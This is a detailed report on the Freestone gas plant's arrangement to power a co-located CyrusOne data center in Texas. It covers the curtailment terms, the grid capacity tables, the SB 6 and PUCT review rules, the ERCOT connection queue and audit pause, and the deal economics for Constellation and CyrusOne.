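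CyrusOne cannot avoid curtailment by arranging for others to use less power. According to the law firm White & Case, the PUCT's conditions rule out "bring your own capacity" schemes, in which a data center offers capacity from elsewhere, such as a network of household batteries. Latitude Media reports that data centers receive no payment for this curtailment and cannot join other programs that pay customers to reduce demand. The cost of generators, fuel or lost computing therefore falls on CyrusOne or its tenant, unless Calpine has agreed to share it.

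CyrusOne gives residents a slightly different account from ERCOT's. It says that ERCOT would issue Energy Emergency Alerts and the local utility would then have the campus curtail its load. ERCOT says it can act before an emergency and instruct the plant and the data center directly. The campus might therefore have to curtail more often than residents would expect from CyrusOne's account. How often will depend on how close demand comes to the available supply on the Texas grid.

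### How much power would be left for others

The figures below start from the plant's summer capacity of 1,032 MW, to which each gas turbine contributes 167 MW and each steam turbine 182 MW. A block has two gas turbines and one steam turbine:

(2 × 167 MW) + 182 MW = 516 MW.

When one gas turbine shuts down, the plant loses that turbine's 167 MW. It also loses roughly 91 MW from the steam turbine, because the gas turbine's exhaust heat makes about half the steam in its block. The total loss is about 258 MW, a quarter of the plant's capacity, which leaves 774 MW.

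The table shows the flow at the grid connection in MW when the data center draws its full contracted amount. Positive numbers are power available to other customers, and negative numbers are power the site takes from the grid. In the last column, the data center instead draws no power from the site, because it has shut down or is running entirely on its backup generators.

| Condition of the plant | No data center | 380 MW data center | 760 MW data center | Either size, fully curtailed |
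|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything running | 1,032 | 652 | 272 | 1,032 |
| One gas turbine out | 774 | 394 | 14 | 774 |
| One block out | 516 | 136 | −244 | 516 |
| Whole plant out | 0 | −380 | −760 | 0 |

When the whole plant is running, the data center's two phases together use almost three quarters of the power that would otherwise go to the grid. If one gas turbine is out of service while both phases are drawing power, the site has almost nothing left to export. If a whole block were out, the site would draw far more power from the grid than it supplied.

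In every row, curtailment frees 380 MW for Phase 1 or 760 MW for both phases, even when the plant is completely out, because the data center then stops drawing that amount from the rest of the grid. Curtailment frees less power if the data center is running below its maximum. If Phase 1 were drawing 80% of its 380 MW when the instruction came, curtailment would free 304 MW.

Losing a steam turbine would cut the plant's output by at least 182 MW. The block's gas turbines can keep running only if the plant can send the steam made from their exhaust around the steam turbine and cool it. Otherwise, the whole block has to stop. The gas turbines can't run without making steam because, according to GridInfo's data, their exhaust can't bypass the boilers.

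Part of the power in the table also belongs commercially to Rayburn. When Calpine sold Rayburn a quarter of the plant, it said the cooperative would receive 25% of the net economic benefit of the output. A quarter of the summer capacity is 258 MW. After Phase 1, the remaining 652 MW would cover Rayburn's share and leave 394 MW for Calpine's other customers, but after both phases there would be almost nothing left for them.

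An outage would leave less power to divide. With one gas turbine out, Rayburn's quarter would be about 194 MW, but the site would export only 14 MW if it served both phases. If Rayburn still received its full share, Calpine would need to supply or pay for the other 180 MW, which could come from its other Texas plants or the wider market. This is another reason to doubt that CyrusOne's supply depends on Freestone alone.

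Over a full year, the two phases at full draw would use 6.66 million MWh, slightly more than the plant produced in 2025. Unless Calpine generated more power there than it did that year, the site as a whole would take more power from the grid than it sent out.

The reduced exports could also cost the companies money. According to White & Case, they can face liability if the arrangement makes a shared transmission asset carry at least 25% less power than expected. On a summer day with the whole plant running, Phase 1 alone would reduce the flow out of Freestone by 37%, which is above that threshold, though the PUCT may measure expected use differently.

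### Calpine's claim about reliability

Calpine argues that coordinating its plants with data centers improves the grid. When the company expanded the Thad Hill deal, Novotny, who then ran it, said in a release published by CyrusOne that such partnerships "actually enhance grid reliability by curtailing in times of need". The claim is stronger when the arrangement is compared with some alternatives than with others.

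The Freestone arrangement is clearly better than connecting the same data center elsewhere in Texas if it would keep drawing power there during a shortage. Curtailment at Freestone would make as much as 380 MW available in Phase 1 that the data center would still be using at the other site. The advantage shrinks if the data center would also have to curtail at the other site, which is increasingly likely now that SB 6 sets rules for large loads generally.

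The arrangement is much less favorable when compared with having no data center at all. Freestone could already send 1,032 MW to the grid on a summer day, and it can send the same amount, but no more, when the data center curtails completely. If the data center cuts only part of its use, or takes too long to do so, other customers have less power than they would have had without it.

The data center could leave the grid slightly better off in one way. As a steady customer, it might give Calpine a reason to keep both blocks running when it would otherwise have shut one down. If a shortage developed quickly, that block would already be hot and could help at once. The benefit is probably small because Freestone was running heavily before the deal and Calpine can start a cold block in advance when it expects high prices.

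Backup generators could also supply the grid if they produced more power than the data center needs, but the companies haven't announced such a plan. ERCOT describes backup generation as a replacement for the data center's own supply, and CyrusOne's promise to "provide the power to the electric grid" most likely refers to the plant's output.

Timing limits the benefit too. Thirty minutes is fast enough for a shortage that ERCOT sees coming, but far too slow to stop the immediate effects of a large plant tripping. Reserves that respond within seconds or minutes have to do that. A shortage can also last for days, as it did in the February 2021 winter storm. CyrusOne would then need enough fuel to keep its generators running, or a tenant willing to leave its servers off.

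## The Texas rules the connection must pass

The PUCT has to approve the Freestone data center's net metering arrangement with the power plant, and ERCOT has to find room for the data center on the transmission network and then allow it to start drawing power. The PUCT approved the arrangement in May 2026. In August, before the data center was ready to connect, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of proposed data centers across Texas, and ERCOT stopped moving them forward. These state decisions matter more because Texas counties have little authority to refuse a data center.

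### SB 6's general rules

The Texas Legislature passed SB 6 on 29 May 2025, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025), and it took effect when Abbott signed it on 20 June. The law covers customers with a peak demand of at least 75 MW, although the law firm Balch & Bingham (2025) notes that the PUCT may set a lower threshold. The threshold applies to the total load at a single site, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a House committee's version, so a developer can't avoid the rules by building a campus in small stages. Each phase at Freestone is, by itself, about five times the threshold.

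A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of whether the transmission network can serve its project. It must show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest in the land. It must also disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. Developers often request connections in several places and build in only one. If a utility builds lines for a customer who never connects, it has to recover the cost from its other customers.

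The $100,000 fee is unlikely to deter well-funded developers. At Freestone, it is 0.02% of the $500 million that CyrusOne gives as its minimum investment. The law's requirement of a financial commitment is a stronger test. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* lists several forms this commitment can take, including contributions to construction and security for major equipment that the customer agrees to pay for early. CyrusOne's promise to pay for transmission upgrades therefore overlaps with what the state could require anyway.

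Site control should be easy to prove for Phase 1, where CyrusOne has already broken ground. Phase 2 is less certain because CyrusOne was still buying the land when the Freestone County Times described its plans. A signed purchase contract might be enough, depending on which legal interests the PUCT accepts.

Developers also have to disclose backup generators that can't export power to the grid but could supply at least half of the site's demand. For Phase 1, CyrusOne would have to tell the utility if it planned to install at least 190 MW of such generators. In an emergency, ERCOT can require large loads to run their own generators or reduce their demand, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

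Large loads that connect after 31 December 2025 are subject to compulsory curtailment. They must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during "firm load shed", when ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Both phases at Freestone fall under this rule, regardless of the contract's date, because neither had connected by the end of 2025.

### The review of net metering arrangements

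SB 6 sets up a separate review for large loads that share a connection with an existing power plant. A new plant built along with a data center leaves other customers with as much power as before, but an existing plant that starts to serve a data center has less power to sell them. In its analysis of the bill, the Texas Legislature described this as removing capacity from the ERCOT market. It made such arrangements subject to the PUCT's approval.

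The plant's owner starts the review by notifying ERCOT, which then has 120 days to study the arrangement and send its findings to the PUCT. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. If the PUCT misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead by default, according to Pillsbury. The local utility can object during the review, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The PUCT's rule setting out the procedure, section 25.205, appeared in the Texas Register on 10 April 2026. Calpine was among the companies that commented on the draft rule.

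ERCOT's study covers whether the transmission system would remain secure and whether the grid would have enough generation (resource adequacy), as Vegas and colleagues told ERCOT's board in September 2025.

### Which plants need the review

The review applies to plants that ERCOT had registered as "stand-alone" on 1 September 2025, according to the text of the statute in Counsel Stack's *Co-location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*. ERCOT's market notice *List of Stand-Alone Generation Resources* (2025) explains that ERCOT counted generators as stand-alone if they were in its grid model on that date and had no private use network load at the same facility.

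ERCOT's list, *Stand Alone Generation Resources as of 09.01.25* (2025), includes all six Freestone generators but not Pin Oak. The six generators have a combined listed capacity of 1,098 MW, within 1 MW of the plant size in the PUCT's approval.

Lawyers have described the cut-off date in different ways. In *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*, Brown, Gerbas and Irvin apply it to the deal, saying the PUCT must approve arrangements that companies enter into from 1 September 2025. The statute applies the date to the plant's registration and requires notice before the companies implement the arrangement. Freestone needs the review under either reading because the plant is on the list and the companies announced their agreement in February 2026.

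SB 6 has two exemptions. One covers a plant whose registration already included a large customer on the site when the plant first started up, even if that customer began using power later. The other covers a plant whose majority owner on 1 January 2025 was also the customer's parent company. A plant owner can claim either one by sending evidence and a sworn statement to ERCOT, which reviews them with PUCT staff.

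Neither exemption applies to Freestone. The plant opened more than two decades before CyrusOne planned its campus, and at the start of 2025 Calpine owned most of the plant, while KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners owned CyrusOne.

### The conditions

For plants that can raise their output on demand, including gas plants such as Freestone, the PUCT must require either the plant to provide full replacement capacity or the data center to curtail completely "in advance of an anticipated emergency condition", in Butler Snow's summary.

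CyrusOne's account of curtailment differs from ERCOT's, probably because CyrusOne described something close to the requirement for every new large load, while ERCOT described the stricter condition for net metering.

The PUCT can also require the data center to reduce its load, or the plant to make capacity available, during other specified events. It can hold the companies responsible for transmission equipment that their arrangement leaves underused. If it sets conditions without an end date, it must review them at least every five years, so the terms at Freestone could change during the life of the campus.

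The PUCT clarified the extent of the curtailment duty in July 2026, when it ruled on the second data center at the wind farm in Armstrong County. The two data centers there would together use about 525 MW, almost twice the wind farm's capacity. The developer cited this difference to argue for lighter curtailment requirements at the second one, but the PUCT refused, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. White & Case concludes that a data center may have to curtail more than the capacity of its paired generator.

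Freestone's full capacity is larger than the campus's 760 MW, so the same argument would matter only during an outage. On a summer day with one of its two blocks out of service, the plant would have 516 MW of capacity. If the PUCT applied the Armstrong reasoning, the data center would still have to give up all 760 MW.

### The decision on Freestone

Constellation reported the PUCT's approval on 11 May 2026, 91 days after it announced the deal. If Calpine waited for the announcement before notifying ERCOT, ERCOT and the PUCT finished in about half of the 180 days allowed. If they used all 180 days, Calpine must have notified ERCOT by about mid-November 2025. Either way, ERCOT probably did most of its study under the interim procedure it introduced in September 2025, since the PUCT's permanent rule appeared only a month before Constellation reported the approval.

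Constellation didn't list the conditions when it reported the approval. The table shows which facts decide how each rule applies to the two phases.

| Rule | Deciding facts | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 6 connection standards | Total load at the site of at least 75 MW | Applies | Applies, even if CyrusOne builds it separately |
| Equipment for emergency curtailment | Connection after 31 December 2025 | Applies | Applies |
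| PUCT review of net metering | Stand-alone plant on 1 September 2025; new large load behind the meter | Approved, with conditions | Within the approved 760 MW |
| ERCOT connection process | New load of at least 75 MW | Category not disclosed | Category not disclosed |

Phase 2 could need a new decision if the plans change. The approval covers a 760 MW data center behind the meter, but the companies have announced only exclusivity for the second 380 MW. If another customer took CyrusOne's place, or if Phase 2 grew beyond 380 MW, Calpine would probably have to notify ERCOT again. If Phase 2 took its power in front of the meter, it would not need the net metering review, but SB 6's general rules and ERCOT's connection process would still apply.

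### Why Thad Hill is different

ERCOT's list of stand-alone plants has no entry for Thad Hill or Bosque, although Calpine's plant there was running well before September 2025. This is probably because ERCOT's model already showed a customer behind the meter at the site. That customer may have been the CyrusOne data center, since the companies signed their first contract in July 2025 and construction had begun by then.

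If so, the Thad Hill campus avoided the PUCT review that Freestone had to pass. Its second phase, which the companies announced in November 2025, would also have avoided review, because the statute's test depends on the plant. The later contract would have needed approval under Brown and colleagues' reading. The general SB 6 rules still apply to Thad Hill if it connects after 2025. However, because Thad Hill would not have needed the review, how smoothly its contracts were completed is a poor guide to how long approval takes at a plant on ERCOT's list.

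### From single studies to Batch Zero

The PUCT's approval allows the data center and the plant to share a connection. The data center also needs transmission capacity for times when the plant is down, and ERCOT decides how much is available.

Until 2026, ERCOT reviewed large loads one project at a time. Each study had to assume which other projects would go ahead, and a new request nearby could make the results out of date. ERCOT said the process had become lengthy and repetitive as requests multiplied. In June 2026 it was tracking requests for more than 438 GW, nearly 89% from data centers.

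By August the total had reached about 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever recorded. The 36 GW added in about two months equaled 47 campuses the size of both Freestone phases combined. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* cautions that neither total is a forecast of what companies will build. Many requests are speculative, and some developers have requested connections for the same project in more than one place.

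In March 2026, ERCOT proposed a joint study of many projects and called the first round Batch Zero. The study would divide the available transmission capacity among the projects, according to Foley & Lardner's *ERCOT's Proposed "Batch Zero" Process*. ERCOT's board adopted the rules on 2 June and the PUCT approved them on 18 June, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

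Batch Zero has two main groups of projects. The first is "base load", in which ERCOT plans to include many of the projects that it or the utilities have already studied. Their demand forms part of the starting point for the new study. The second is the other qualifying projects, which ERCOT then studies and allocates capacity to. Projects that don't qualify must wait for the next batch. Utility Dive reports that about 44 GW of projects qualified in the area served by Oncor, the utility that connects Freestone.

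Developers had to submit most of their forms to the local utility by 10 July, and the utilities had until 24 July to send them to ERCOT. ERCOT's page for applicants, *Large Load Integration*, includes two options that let developers accept limits in return for different treatment in the study. A developer can commit to operating its data center as a "controllable load", whose power use ERCOT can adjust. A data center that shares a connection with a power plant can apply as a "withdrawal-limited" private use network, which caps how much power the site takes from the grid.

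A cap could make it easier to connect a site like Freestone, because ERCOT would not have to plan for it to import 760 MW when the whole plant is down. But the data center would need to use less power or run its own generators during a plant outage. This would weaken the "full access to the grid" that Dominguez has promoted as an advantage of Constellation's sites beside gas plants. Calpine and CyrusOne have not said whether they applied for either option.

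At the end of the study, each successful project is supposed to receive an allocation in MW. LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an anonymous tracker that cites ERCOT's board documents, explains that later studies cannot reopen the allocation. The developer makes the allocation firm by signing a connection agreement and providing the required financial commitments. The original timetable set 7 August 2026 for ERCOT to tell utilities how it had classified each project, 31 August for the final list and 9 April 2027 for the results. Work on the next batch could begin in June 2027.

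### The pause

ERCOT missed the first of those dates. On 3 August, Abbott sent it a letter directing it to carry out a verification process before advancing any data center toward a connection. ERCOT announced the same day, in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), that it would not send out the classifications due on 7 August.

Abbott asked for information on each data center's power supply, expected use of electricity and water, and public financial assistance. He also asked about ownership and finances, and warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they didn't provide the information, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that within a week, operators including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara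 had committed to the governor's standards.

Constellation told investors in August that the pause had affected several of its projects. Dave Dardis, its chief of external affairs and growth officer, called Abbott's questions "pretty reasonable" and linked the order to the coming midterm elections. He described the order as temporary and expected no "meaningful delay", Utility Dive reports. The company had a commercial interest in reassuring investors, but its reasoning was plausible, since a developer ready to build should already know how much water and power it will use.

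The audit is taking longer than that reasoning suggests. At a PUCT meeting on 20 August, ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, said ERCOT was aiming to file the results on 10 December, more than four months after Abbott's letter. The PUCT would then have about a week to read them before its December meeting. Seely also said ERCOT would not finish Batch Zero by 9 April 2027 and did not yet have a new date, according to Utility Dive.

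For the audit, ERCOT is verifying that the roughly 300 data centers in Batch Zero meet the conditions for their place in the study. It is also surveying data centers and cryptocurrency facilities of 25 MW or more about their effects on the state and local communities. The survey covers more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), including projects too small for Batch Zero.

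ERCOT published the community questions on 18 September, while it was still checking whether large projects were ready to build, as Weber reports in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). It was still revising some of its verification questions in October, and the latest guide for two types of base load on its page for applicants is dated the 14th of that month. A developer and its utility must each submit a sworn statement with their answers.

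In early December, the target date for the audit was still a few days away. Even if the audit finished on time, the date for resuming connections would remain uncertain because ERCOT would still need to classify the projects, complete the study and set new deadlines. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, warned in August that the Texas Legislature's regular session, which begins in January 2027, could bring further delay.

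### Freestone's position in the queue

Neither Constellation nor ERCOT has named the projects that the pause affected. Freestone is probably one of them, because Constellation said that "several" projects were involved and had announced only two CyrusOne campuses in Texas, Freestone and Thad Hill. The company may also have been counting unannounced projects. The PUCT's approval in May does not exempt Freestone, since Abbott's instruction covers every data center going through the connection process.

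Freestone has a reasonable case for inclusion in the base load group. ERCOT had to study the arrangement before the PUCT could approve it, and CyrusOne says load studies confirm that the network can handle the campus's load. These studies may not qualify, however, because ERCOT has specific criteria for accepting earlier studies. ERCOT could also treat the phases differently, since Phase 1 is under contract and under construction, while Phase 2 is neither.

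A separate group of projects was closer to connecting when the pause began. Seely told the PUCT that 17 large loads, mostly data centers, had passed a stability assessment and planned to come online later in 2026. Their combined demand would reach about 6.6 GW over roughly five years. They needed only ERCOT's permission to energize, but according to Utility Dive, that would have to wait for some form of the audit. The Freestone substation and the Thad Hill data center could each be in this group, because the substation was due to be energized and the data center to open in the fourth quarter.

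The pause may not affect CyrusOne much if it ends soon, because the company broke ground at Freestone only in June and its buildings are unlikely to be ready before the second half of 2027. The pause is more likely to affect the substation, which Constellation expected to energize before the end of 2026. If ERCOT's new timetable runs well into 2027, Calpine could have a finished substation that it is not yet allowed to use to supply the data center.

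## Why Constellation and CyrusOne want the deal

Constellation wants more income from gas plants that earn modest margins in the Texas power market, and CyrusOne wants a large supply of electricity sooner than it could build its own. The companies have not disclosed the price, but publicly available data give a rough idea of what each could gain. The contract could substantially raise the Freestone plant's income while barely changing Constellation's total earnings.

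### The Calpine purchase

Constellation agreed in January 2025 to buy Calpine from a group of investors led by Energy Capital Partners. According to Good (2025), the price was about $16.4 billion, consisting of $4.5 billion in cash and 50 million new Constellation shares. Constellation also took on about $12.7 billion of Calpine's net debt. The total is $29.1 billion, but Constellation's headline figure was $26.6 billion, probably because it subtracted the value of some tax benefits and the cash it expected Calpine to generate before the sale closed.

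The deal closed on 7 January 2026, as Constellation (2026) announced that day. By then the shares had risen from about $238 each under the original terms to about $346, the value implied by the $21.8 billion purchase price in Quartr's *Constellation Energy (CEG) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

Dominguez gave investors two main reasons for adding Calpine's gas plants to a nuclear fleet. One was growth in Texas. "What we didn't have is enough exposure to Texas," he said, and Good reports that the purchase would raise the state's share of the company's generating capacity from 11% to 23%. The other was that large technology companies could buy a mix of steady, carbon-free power from nuclear plants and power from gas plants, which can raise their output when demand peaks. Calpine also owned no coal plants, which Dominguez called "a bright line" for the company and many of its shareholders.

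Freestone supports the Texas argument better than the blending argument. Constellation could also offer CyrusOne's tenant nuclear electricity from the South Texas Project, a plant it partly owns on the same grid, but the companies haven't announced any such sale. Calpine had also signed its first contract with CyrusOne, at Thad Hill, before Constellation bought Calpine, and Dominguez acknowledged in May 2026 that Calpine's Texas work was already under way at the time of the purchase.

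Constellation brought a stronger credit rating, which matters to a customer that depends on its supplier for many years. Dominguez said in March, in Constellation's *CEG Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, that the rating let Calpine's sales team pursue business that had been out of its reach.

### The plants Constellation had to sell

Regulators worried that the combined company could raise electricity prices in areas where both had plants. FERC approved the purchase in July 2025 on condition that Constellation sell four Calpine plants on the PJM grid totaling nearly 3,550 MW, according to Utility Dive. The Justice Department and the Texas attorney general then required Constellation to sell six plants in Delaware, Pennsylvania and Texas.

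The settlement added two large gas plants to FERC's four. The American Public Power Association identifies them as the 828 MW York 2 plant in Pennsylvania and the 605 MW Jack Fusco plant outside Houston. Constellation also had to give up a minority stake in the 385 MW Gregory plant near Corpus Christi. Smith, Constellation's chief financial officer, told investors in March that the company had not expected to sell so much, and that York 2 and Jack Fusco were efficient and contributed meaningfully to earnings.

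In August 2026, the investment company LS Power agreed to buy the Houston plant from Constellation, according to *LS Power Acquiring 606-MW Texas Gas-Fired Plant From Constellation* (Proctor, 2026). The plant is called Brazos Valley in the sale, but its size and location match those of Jack Fusco. In November, Constellation fulfilled its obligations by completing the sale of about 4.4 GW of PJM plants to LS Power, according to *Constellation concludes natural gas-fired power plants sale* (Venna, 2026).

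Regulators did not require Constellation to sell Freestone. The company kept most of Calpine's Texas plants, along with the land and grid connections it now markets to data center developers.

### What an existing plant is worth

LS Power agreed to pay $860 million for Brazos Valley's 606 MW, or about $1,420 per kilowatt (kW), according to Utility Dive. In March, Dominguez had estimated that a new combined-cycle plant would cost about $3,000 per kW to build, up from his earlier figure of $2,500. He based the new estimate on what he was hearing at industry conferences. His company owns a large existing fleet, so it benefits when investors believe that replacements are expensive.

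The $3,000 is the cost of building a plant with its whole working life ahead of it, while the $1,420 is the price a buyer would pay for an older plant's remaining earnings, after allowing for repairs and the risk that Texas power prices stay low. The buyer can also start earning money from the plant immediately.

Those earnings have been too low to justify building new. In 2025, the average spark spread for the busier hours in the ERCOT North zone was $16.23 per MWh. Calpine's Texas plants, excluding peaking plants, ran at 60.7% of their capacity, which is equivalent to about 5,317 hours at full output. A plant that earned the average spread for that many hours would make

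5,317 hours × $16.23 per MWh = about $86,300 per MW, or $86 per kW, a year.

That is 6.1% of the Brazos Valley price but only 2.9% of the cost of a new plant, before wages, maintenance or taxes. Real plants earn somewhat more or less depending on when they run, but a gap this wide helps explain why Texas offers public loans for new plants.

Brazos Valley also sold for more per kW than the other plants on average. Smith expected the required sales to bring in about $5.9 billion, or less than $1,200 per kW. At the Brazos Valley price, Calpine's 777 MW share of Freestone would be worth about $1.1 billion. This is a rough estimate, because Freestone may differ from Brazos Valley in condition and efficiency, and a co-owner holds the other quarter.

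A long contract can raise a plant's value by adding income on top of the market price and by making that income more predictable, so that lenders and buyers discount it less for risk. It may also give the owner a reason to keep an old plant running. S&P Global Ratings wrote in January 2025 that growth in the digital economy had extended the lives of Calpine's gas plants "well into the 2040s". Freestone would be more than 40 years old by then.

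Smith said the bidders for Brazos Valley saw the potential for gas plants to run more often. The prices of plants without data center contracts may therefore already include part of the value of new demand.

### Low power prices in Texas

ERCOT North power averaged $37.33 per MWh in the busier hours of 2025. Dominguez told investors in August 2026 that wholesale prices in ERCOT were low, and blamed batteries and other new supply that had started up before the data centers they were meant to serve. Batteries charge when power is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, often in the early evening. This lowers prices in the hours when gas plants would otherwise earn the most.

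His explanation is plausible, since large data centers take longer to build than batteries. But prices may not recover as soon as the data centers open. Developers could keep adding batteries and solar farms, and the state's pause on new connections delays the demand that Constellation is counting on.

Traders in the forward market, where companies agree today on a price for power delivered in later years, are also less optimistic than Constellation. In May, Morgan Stanley analyst David Arcaro asked why forward prices in ERCOT were weak when so many data centers were planned. Calpine's Novotny replied that prices for the years after 2029 seemed to reflect only 10,000 to 15,000 MW of new demand from large customers. He thought new demand closer to 30,000 MW would put upward pressure on prices. Developers had requested more than 400,000 MW, but Novotny said Constellation expected nothing near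 that.

The disagreement is over how much of the queue will turn into working data centers, and when. If the market's expectations for demand are correct, Calpine's Texas plants face several more years of low margins, and a contract that pays extra for a connection and a reliable supply becomes more valuable.

If Constellation is right that power prices will rise, a contract with a fixed total price could be a mistake, because Calpine would be selling power at a price based on today's weak market. A contract at the market price plus a fixed premium would suit Constellation's view better, because Calpine would earn the premium now and still gain from higher prices later. CyrusOne's tenant might prefer a fixed price because it would protect the tenant from that rise.

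Constellation hopes to earn more from its gas plants even without further contracts. Dominguez said in March that combined-cycle plants across ERCOT have spare capacity about 90% of the time, and that data centers would use more of it. Smith estimated that running the whole gas fleet 1% to 2% more would add $0.10 to $0.20 to annual earnings per share. Freestone has less room to increase output than most plants, since it already produced about 71% of its maximum in 2025.

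Calpine would also gain much more from a general rise in Texas power prices than from a rise in the price CyrusOne pays. About 9,000 MW of plants running at Calpine's 2025 average would produce roughly 48 million MWh a year. An extra $1 of margin per MWh would bring in $48 million, although Calpine wouldn't at first earn more on power it has already sold in advance.

### What the premium could add

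With Phase 1 at full use, each extra $1 per MWh is worth about $3.3 million a year to Calpine. The actual price is secret, so the table is an illustration. It includes the $10 to $25 per MWh that Constellation estimates for similar new contracts.

| Premium per MWh | Before tax, at full use | Before tax, at 80% use | After tax, per Constellation share, at full use | Share of expected 2026 earnings |
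|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3.3 million | $2.7 million | $0.01 | 0.1% |
| $5 | $16.6 million | $13.3 million | $0.03 | 0.3% |
| $10 | $33.3 million | $26.6 million | $0.07 | 0.6% |
| $15 | $49.9 million | $39.9 million | $0.10 | 0.9% |
| $25 | $83.2 million | $66.6 million | $0.17 | 1.5% |

The last two columns are based on an assumed tax rate of 25% and about 361 million shares, which is the market value Intrinsic Alpha lists divided by the share price it lists. Constellation expects adjusted earnings of $11 to $12 per share in 2026. The table uses the midpoint of $11.50, or about $4.2 billion in total.

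These results are close to Constellation's own estimate. Smith said in March that another 1,000 MW of long-term gas contracts could add $0.20 to $0.50 per share, which scales to $0.08 to $0.19 for 380 MW. Phase 2 would double every dollar figure in the table at the same premium and level of use.

Phase 1 is a small contract for Constellation as a whole, but it is much larger relative to Freestone's earnings. At average 2025 prices, and with the plant using about 7.9 MMBtu of gas per MWh, its electricity sold for roughly $13.50 per MWh more than the fuel cost. Calpine's share of the output was 4.86 million MWh, so its margin after fuel would have been about $66 million. A premium of $10 per MWh on Phase 1 would increase that margin by about half, and a premium of $25 would more than double it.

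Constellation has to subtract its own costs from any premium. These include the new substation, unless CyrusOne is paying for it, and whatever Calpine must spend to keep the data center supplied when the plant is down.

The deal may be worth more as an example for other sites than for the money it brings in. Many of Calpine's Texas plants would need the same PUCT review before they could share a connection with a new data center, and Freestone has passed it. Dominguez called the approval "an important signal to the market" about what such projects can expect. He said investors worried in 2025 that SB 6 would greatly limit data centers in Texas, but that companies began signing deals once they knew the requirements. Three months later, the governor's audit showed the requirements could still change.

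### What CyrusOne gains

CyrusOne could have looked for another site on the Texas grid or built its own power plant. If ERCOT lets it connect, a data center at Freestone could plausibly open in the second half of 2027, less than two years after the companies announced their agreement. Building a new plant would almost certainly have taken longer. Even Pin Oak, a simpler kind of plant than Freestone, took more than three years, and manufacturers of large gas turbines have several years of orders to fill.

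The time saved compared with another grid site is harder to judge. A project that missed Batch Zero faces a longer wait, but the Freestone campus also has to go through ERCOT's process and needed the PUCT's approval. Its advantage is that strong transmission lines already reach the site, so the utility should have less to build.

Constellation may face a similar delay at its Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It plans to restart the plant in 2027, but studies by the grid operator PJM indicated that the full connection might not be ready until 2031. Crane will supply power to the grid rather than draw it, and PJM's rules differ from ERCOT's, but in both cases a company can have its own equipment ready years before the transmission network can handle it.

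An early opening is valuable because so little finished space is empty. The property firm CBRE put vacancy in the main data center markets at 1.4% of 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). That is about 150 MW across all of those markets, and Phase 1 at Freestone is about two and a half times as large. A tenant that needs hundreds of megawatts in one place therefore has to wait for new construction.

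Building a plant wouldn't clearly have been cheaper either. At $3,000 per kW, a new 380 MW plant would cost $1.14 billion. If its owner needed 10% of that each year to cover financing and profit, in line with the minimum return Constellation seeks on new projects, the cost per MWh at full use would be:

- $34 for the capital
- $21 for gas, at the average Texas price for 2025 and a typical plant's efficiency

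The total of $55 leaves out staff, maintenance and backup power for when the plant breaks down. Buying power at the 2025 average market price plus a premium of $10 to $25 would cost $47 to $62. These estimates are too rough to show which option is cheaper, but they suggest that CyrusOne is mainly paying to get power sooner.

Sharing the plant's connection could also offset part of the premium. Based on Moorty's figure, it would save at least $19 million a year in transmission charges, or about $5.70 per MWh at full use. That would cover more than half of a $10-per-MWh premium if CyrusOne keeps the whole saving and the state doesn't change how it divides these charges.

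CyrusOne may not bear the cost of power, since owners of large data centers commonly pass electricity bills on to their tenants. If CyrusOne does this at Freestone, it collects rent sooner because the data center opens earlier, while the tenant pays most of the premium. The tenant may accept that because idle AI chips bring in no revenue and electricity is usually a small part of the cost of running them.

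A secure power supply should also help CyrusOne sell shares to the public, which it is preparing to do. Investors are likely to value a planned data center more highly if it has a power contract.

### Building before the connection is certain

When CyrusOne broke ground in June 2026, it had the PUCT's approval to share the plant's connection but no final allocation of transmission capacity. The governor ordered the audit two months later.

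Starting construction early makes sense if the connection arrives roughly on time. Construction takes more than a year, so a developer that waited for every approval would open most of a year later. If the connection came a year late, CyrusOne would pay $35 million in interest, assuming a 7% rate on the minimum investment of $500 million. It would also lose rent, and the tenant might have a right to leave.

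CyrusOne can limit its risk by spending in stages, paying for roads, foundations and outer walls first and for much of the expensive electrical and cooling equipment later. It can also hold off on Phase 2.

Calpine risks less than CyrusOne if ERCOT delays the data center. Calpine would lose the premium for a time and might have money tied up in an idle substation, but the Freestone plant would continue to sell all its electricity. CyrusOne would have no comparable income from an unconnected data center. It therefore has a strong reason to want the contract to protect it against a late connection, but Calpine would probably be reluctant to offer that protection for delays caused by the state.

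### How investors reacted

Constellation's shares rose by up to 4% on 9 February, which Bloomberg linked to the announcement. That was a large rise for a contract of this size. At the later share price listed by Intrinsic Alpha, 4% of the company was worth about $3.8 billion. If both phases paid a $25 premium at full use for 20 years, Calpine would receive about $3.3 billion before tax. Investors would value that at much less today because most of the money would arrive years later.

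Investors may have taken the deal as a sign that Constellation would sign more like it, though the wider market or other news could also have lifted the shares that day. The 4% gain was the day's peak and may not have lasted until the close.

Analysts have since shown more interest in Constellation's nuclear plants. Of the seven who asked questions on the May call, only Julien Dumoulin-Smith of Jefferies mentioned the Freestone approval, when he asked how much new generation or curtailment customers would need to offer in future deals. Dominguez replied that the mix would vary too much between customers for a general ratio to be useful. Several other questions were about the rules in PJM, where Constellation hopes to sign much larger contracts for nuclear power.

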